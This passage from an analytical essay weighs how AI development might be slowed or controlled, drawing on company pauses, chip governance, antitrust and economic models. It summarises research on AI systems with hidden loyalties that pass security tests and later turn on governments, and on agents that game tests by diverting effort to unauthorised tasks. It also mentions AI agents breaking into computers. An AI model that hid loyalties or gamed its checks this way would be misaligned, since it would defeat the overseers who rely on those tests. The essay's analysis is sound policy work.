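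This fits Anthropic's earlier position. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. According to thezvi, the prospectus contains the same condition, since it allows embedded evaluators but makes any other pacing depend on the whole industry.

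Critics can reasonably object that Anthropic gives up very little by setting this condition. A company that promises to slow down only when everyone else does can support restraint in public while developing AI as fast as before. Anthropic's defenders can reply that slowing down alone might only change which company leads. Both could be right, so it would be more informative to see whether Anthropic accepts an enforceable agreement when someone offers one.

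President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September, four days after OpenAI announced its wider pause. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may train more capable models. An auditor could still make a difference by documenting broken promises, but the companies would decide how to respond.

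The government was also unwilling to impose a slowdown. Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Condon reports that shortly afterwards Trump told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and would keep its lead. That left the companies without the government support the employees had asked for.

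### Customers, investors and rival states

Companies speak most clearly about the danger of falling behind competitors. Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar safety measures, Yeni Şafak reports. It had already acted on this concern in February 2026, when it dropped a promise in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

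A competitor matters mainly because it can take customers. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a developer that stopped improving its models could lose much of its business within a year. The loss would depend on the length of the pause. If a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and both advance at the same speed, a two-week pause would reduce its lead to three and a half months, and a six-month pause would put it two months behind.

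A short pause might even raise revenue for a while. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so if it stopped a training run, it could use some of the freed capacity to sell more access to Claude. Fear of losing customers therefore better explains why a company would avoid a long unilateral pause than why a particular pause lasted 11 days instead of 20.

The fear of losing investors is harder to document. The founders' votes protect Anthropic's managers from dismissal by ordinary shareholders, but they can't make anyone buy new shares. A developer with large commitments to pay for compute may need to raise money again, and a long pause would make that harder. At the sale price of $83, each founder also had shares worth nearly $20 billion, so a 10 per cent fall would cost each about $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, so each would personally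 bear about $400 million of that loss.

Investors might also want more caution. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm its business. A shareholder who worries about this has a reason to support a pause at Anthropic, and a stronger reason to support one at every developer.

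Fear of rival states appears most plainly in Trump's remarks. Anthropic has also long warned of AI falling into authoritarian hands, according to KSL, and its insistence on worldwide agreement would make little sense if it worried only about American competitors. A company that feared only losing customers could accept an American law that slowed all American developers equally, as long as foreign developers could not take its business, but a company that feared China would reject the law even then.

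OpenAI's and Anthropic's own statements therefore best support the explanation that they feared competitors, who could harm them most directly by taking their customers. Fear of China seems to have mattered more to the government, whose help the companies would have needed to slow down together. But none of the pauses lasted long enough to show whether a paused company would have lost its customers and investment to another developer. OpenAI resumed training within two weeks, before most employers had reason to look for a new supplier.

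## What each account implies for control

Controlling advanced AI can mean controlling how fast developers make systems more capable, who uses the systems and for what, or what the systems do. A government could have one kind of control without the others. If it banned larger training runs, it would control the pace, but a company could still use today's models to spy on its staff, and AI agents could still break into other people's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

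Whether sponsors or customers drive development matters most for controlling its pace, because it determines who would have to stop for development to slow. It also affects control over use, since a few owners can decide who gets access more easily than many competing suppliers can. Making systems behave as intended is largely a technical problem, but somebody has to pay for the work, and who has a reason to pay depends on which account is correct.

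### Chips as a point of control

If a few sponsors drive development, a government that wants to slow it has few parties to restrain, and all of them need chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are easier to regulate than the other inputs to a model, data and algorithms. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a data centre with thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, which cannot be copied the way an algorithm can. Inspectors can measure how much computing the chips provide, and a few companies control the main steps of the supply chain.

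Governments could use these properties to find out who is training what, for example by making cloud companies report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could also influence who gets computing power, and so slow AI progress as a whole. To enforce limits, they could require chips that connect to only a set number of others, which would cap the size of a training run, or require several parties to approve a risky run before the hardware will carry it out. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and the paper's 19 authors disagree about which are desirable.

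Later proposals are more ambitious. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, drafted an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that countries complied.

A fixed limit on training compute would become less strict over time, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If efficiency triples every year, a training run a hundredth the size of today's largest would match it in about four years, or in two if efficiency improves tenfold every year. But if 88 per cent of the efficiency gains need growing scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 14 per cent under a fixed limit, and the smaller run would take about 35 years to catch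 up. So nobody yet knows how often governments would have to lower the limit.

Limits on chips would constrain developers whatever their motive. Under the demand account, though, many employers would still want to pay for better systems, which would make it profitable to smuggle chips or train models in countries outside the agreement. Sastry and colleagues list evasion among the main difficulties with their ideas.

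### How a small group could take power

A group of sponsors small enough for a government to restrain is also small enough to conspire. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They note that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or warn others. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

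Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to seizing power. A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its products, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. Executives or officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

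Research automation makes the last route more plausible. If a developer's models greatly sped up its research, it might gain a large lead over rivals and the government, and only its leaders would control the best systems. A secretly loyal model that helped build its successors could also pass that loyalty on to them.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against such uses, check models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

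One reply is that no developer has the necessary lead. Several are close together, and open-weight models follow within months, so a government under attack could use systems nearly as good as the attackers'. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about exclusive access, but it does not help against a president who orders loyal systems for the army, since he needs no lead over anyone. He does need an army that has automated most of its work, however, and armies usually buy new equipment slowly. The founders with voting control at most leading developers are also far from commanding an army.

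Another reply is that the leaders of a coup could lose control to the AI they used. Using AI to remove every human check on their power would leave few people to notice if the AI was pursuing its own aims. That risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones who went ahead would make an AI takeover more likely.

### Stopping one developer among many

If demand from many employers drives development, stopping one developer would achieve much less than it would if concentrated investment were the driver. The developer's customers could move to a rival, which could spend some of the added revenue on research.

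A government could instead discourage buyers from automating work. The insurer in the earlier example can pay a clerk $5 to settle a claim, or pay $3 for an AI system and a human check. A tax of more than $2 on each automated claim would make the clerk cheaper. But if the computing cost then fell from $2 to $1, the tax would have to exceed $3 to keep the clerk cheaper.

The tax would also discourage doubtful investors more than convinced ones. In the earlier example of a $100 billion investment, an investor who puts the chance of success at 50% needs a payoff of about $520 billion, while one who puts it at 90% needs about $290 billion. Suppose both expect $600 billion from success. A tax that took a fifth of this would leave $480 billion, so only the doubtful investor would withdraw.

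### Gradual disempowerment

Demand for automation could also deprive people of their influence without anyone deciding that it should. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending, which depends heavily on wages, makes up about 70 per cent.

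As AI becomes cheaper than human workers, the need for them disappears. Firms replace staff because their rivals do, and workers have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon make worthless. Wages then fund less of the spending that determines what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less to lose by neglecting its citizens. If it also automates the police and army, it no longer depends on officers who might refuse an order. Harmful ideas have always needed human communities to survive, but AI systems could spread ideas even as those communities suffered.

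Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

A healthy institution may be able to correct a failing one, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public opinion. Even a successful correction can create a new weakness. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

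*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the response must come after development, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. Limits on training would therefore help little if existing models could already replace many workers.

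### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. In their account, companies first stop hiring juniors, then cut one layer of staff after another as AI improves. Once most income comes from AI, a government gains little revenue from educating people or keeping them healthy, so it stops investing in both.

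Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that a shift towards the Norwegian or Saudi pattern would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. They doubt that one country could solve the problem with a basic income funded by taxing AI companies, because the tax might make that country fall behind others.

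Their evidence shows that resource wealth does not determine how a government treats people. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and each had the same autocrat for decades. Early deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while those in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on how threatened rulers feel. This is somewhat reassuring if citizens can still threaten a government, but much less so if AI systems can predict and suppress unrest.

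### Can owners and voters correct course?

Norway is the best evidence that voters can keep control of a government with a large income from oil. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the harm. Countries might therefore do well if they set up the right institutions before AI income becomes large. But Norway always needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and a country with advanced AI might not.

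Voters might also act too late. In a simplified simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse before full automation, so most people would have little to complain about until late in the transition. But investors in November 2026 already feared that a newly elected Congress would delay data centres. Voters evidently have some power over AI now, while the economy still depends on their work.

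Companies also have human owners, who could insist on human oversight or spend their profits on things people want. But owners who accepted lower profits would tend to lose ground to those who did not. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to supervise closely.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The demand account gives a reason to doubt this assumption. If people who lose their wages buy less, the firms that sell to them will need less automated work, and the money for better AI could run out. Drago and Laine expect companies, states and rich individuals to trade with one another instead. This trade could keep development going, but development would then depend on a few sponsors, even if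 broad demand had started it.

### Can buyers discipline unsafe systems?

Mark Zuckerberg is more optimistic about the market. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the proposed slowdown, he argues that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

This is plausible when the buyer suffers the harm and can see what caused it. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files will soon lose customers. But the July break-in harmed Hugging Face, which had not chosen to run those agents. Suppose an agent saves an employer $1 million a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $10 million of damage to the employer and $500 million to others. The employer's expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it buys the agent, even though the total expected damage is $5.1 million a year.

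Markets might still restrain AI in another way. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which wages adjust until everyone has work. Each firm has AI capacity A, and its agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner cannot dictate the split. The agent chooses b to maximise

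m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The agent values profit as well as the score, perhaps because profit pays for its computing. The remaining term, m, is the share of income that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. If X is total diversion across the economy, ξ is how sensitive the risk is to diversion and ρ is the share of output that survives a disaster, then

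q = 1 − e^(−ξX)  and  m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q

where q is the probability of the disaster.

When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Because useful AI work is now scarcer and labour is cheaper, an extra unit of useful AI work adds more profit. That gives each agent a reason to divert less, even if no customer switches supplier.

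The risk of a disaster weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that a disaster destroys income but leaves the agent's score intact. As diversion makes a disaster more likely, agents gain less from useful work and divert more, which raises the risk further. In his numerical example, a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of output. Agents could end up diverting about 3 per cent or about 87 per cent of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. By his formula, the chance of a disaster is about 14 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second.

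He chose those numbers to illustrate the mechanism. He also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied low diversion with little effect from common risk "for now". This is weak evidence because the AI models have no reliable basis for estimating the values. His model also assumes that firms cannot produce anything without AI, so it leaves out a buyer's strongest response, which is not to use AI at all.

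In Pinter's basic model, under certain conditions, people gain if all firms install slightly less AI capacity. But in an example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity helps in one and causes harm in the other. Extra spending on checking agents' work can also partly offset its own benefit, because if all firms check more, agents do more useful work, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable. Moving money from new capacity to checking works better.

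### Few suppliers, financed by expected customers

In the mixed case, a few suppliers train frontier models, and investors pay for much of the training because they expect revenue from automated work. A government could then slow development long before most customers arrived. If it credibly announced that from 2030 a person must approve every decision an AI system makes about a loan or an insurance claim, investors would expect less revenue and might finance fewer data centres in 2027.

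The suppliers would have strong reasons to resist a joint pause in training, because they need rapid growth to pay for the compute they have promised to buy. If they all paused and sold the spare capacity to customers, AI would become cheaper and spread faster through workplaces. The pause would therefore slow development, but it could speed up the displacement of workers that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

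American competition law may also hinder a joint pause. The Sherman Act forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement to slow AI could be treated as restricting output or slowing innovation. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objects that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want protection from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

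Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, who thinks the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look at whether output falls, whatever the stated purpose. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* identifies a 2014 government statement as the closest precedent. That statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or release dates.

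In late 2026, it was still unclear whether antitrust law allowed AI developers to agree to slow down. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit over alleged coordination of this kind, and in mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was asking its contributors whether such agreements need special protection. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem because the companies would not need an agreement of their own.

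### Measures and conflicts

| Measure | Mainly affects | If sponsors drive development | If demand drives development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | Pace | Effective while frontier training needs many visible chips and few companies own them | Need enforcement almost everywhere, because buyers would pay for evasion |
| Antitrust | Use | Spreads power among more owners | Keeps prices low, which speeds adoption |
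| Liability for harm | Behaviour | Deters sponsors who care about losing money | Makes suppliers or buyers count harm to others, up to what they can pay |
| Taxes on automation | Pace and use | Little effect on a sponsor who does not need revenue | Reduce the savings that attract buyers, if rates rise as AI gets cheaper |
| Public ownership | Use | Could give the public a veto, but makes the state a sponsor | Shares suppliers' profits, but not the savings that employers keep |
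| Audits | Behaviour | Few developers to inspect, though auditors need the power to stop them | Help buyers compare suppliers, but must cover newcomers too |

Liability for all the damage its agent caused would change the employer's decision in the earlier example, because the expected cost of $5.1 million would exceed the $1 million saving. But no company can pay more than it owns. A $5 trillion disaster would cost more than three times Anthropic's value at its share sale, so Anthropic's owners have little financial reason to worry about the part the company could never pay.

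Public ownership would raise less money than people might hope. If the US government owned a tenth of all AI suppliers, and the suppliers kept 40 per cent of the $550 billion market as profit, it would receive $22 billion a year, or about $65 for each American. In the most lucrative case considered earlier, with a market of $4.4 trillion, it would receive about $500 for each American. Employers worldwide would keep $6.6 trillion of saved wages in that case, so a general tax on business profits could raise far more than a stake in the suppliers.

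Some of these measures work against each other. Antitrust makes a coup harder by spreading advanced systems among more companies, but it increases how many must agree to a slowdown. If each developer independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting, four would all accept with a probability of about 66 per cent, and ten with a probability of about 35 per cent. Real developers would watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent, but a single refusal could still undo the agreement. American courts seem unlikely to create this problem soon. Legal 500 reports that a judge had found that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology, but in September 2026 refused to break up that business and imposed rules on its conduct instead.

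Compute limits have the opposite drawback. A government that licensed only a few large training runs could slow development, but it would give itself and the licence holders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could concentrate power. Requiring several independent parties to approve a run would reduce this danger, though any of them could block it for selfish reasons.

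Public ownership can conflict with compute limits as well. A government that relied on AI profits would lose money whenever it restricted training, much as an oil state loses money when it leaves oil in the ground. Taxes on automation create a milder form of the same problem, because a government that spends the revenue on pensions or a basic income needs automation to continue.
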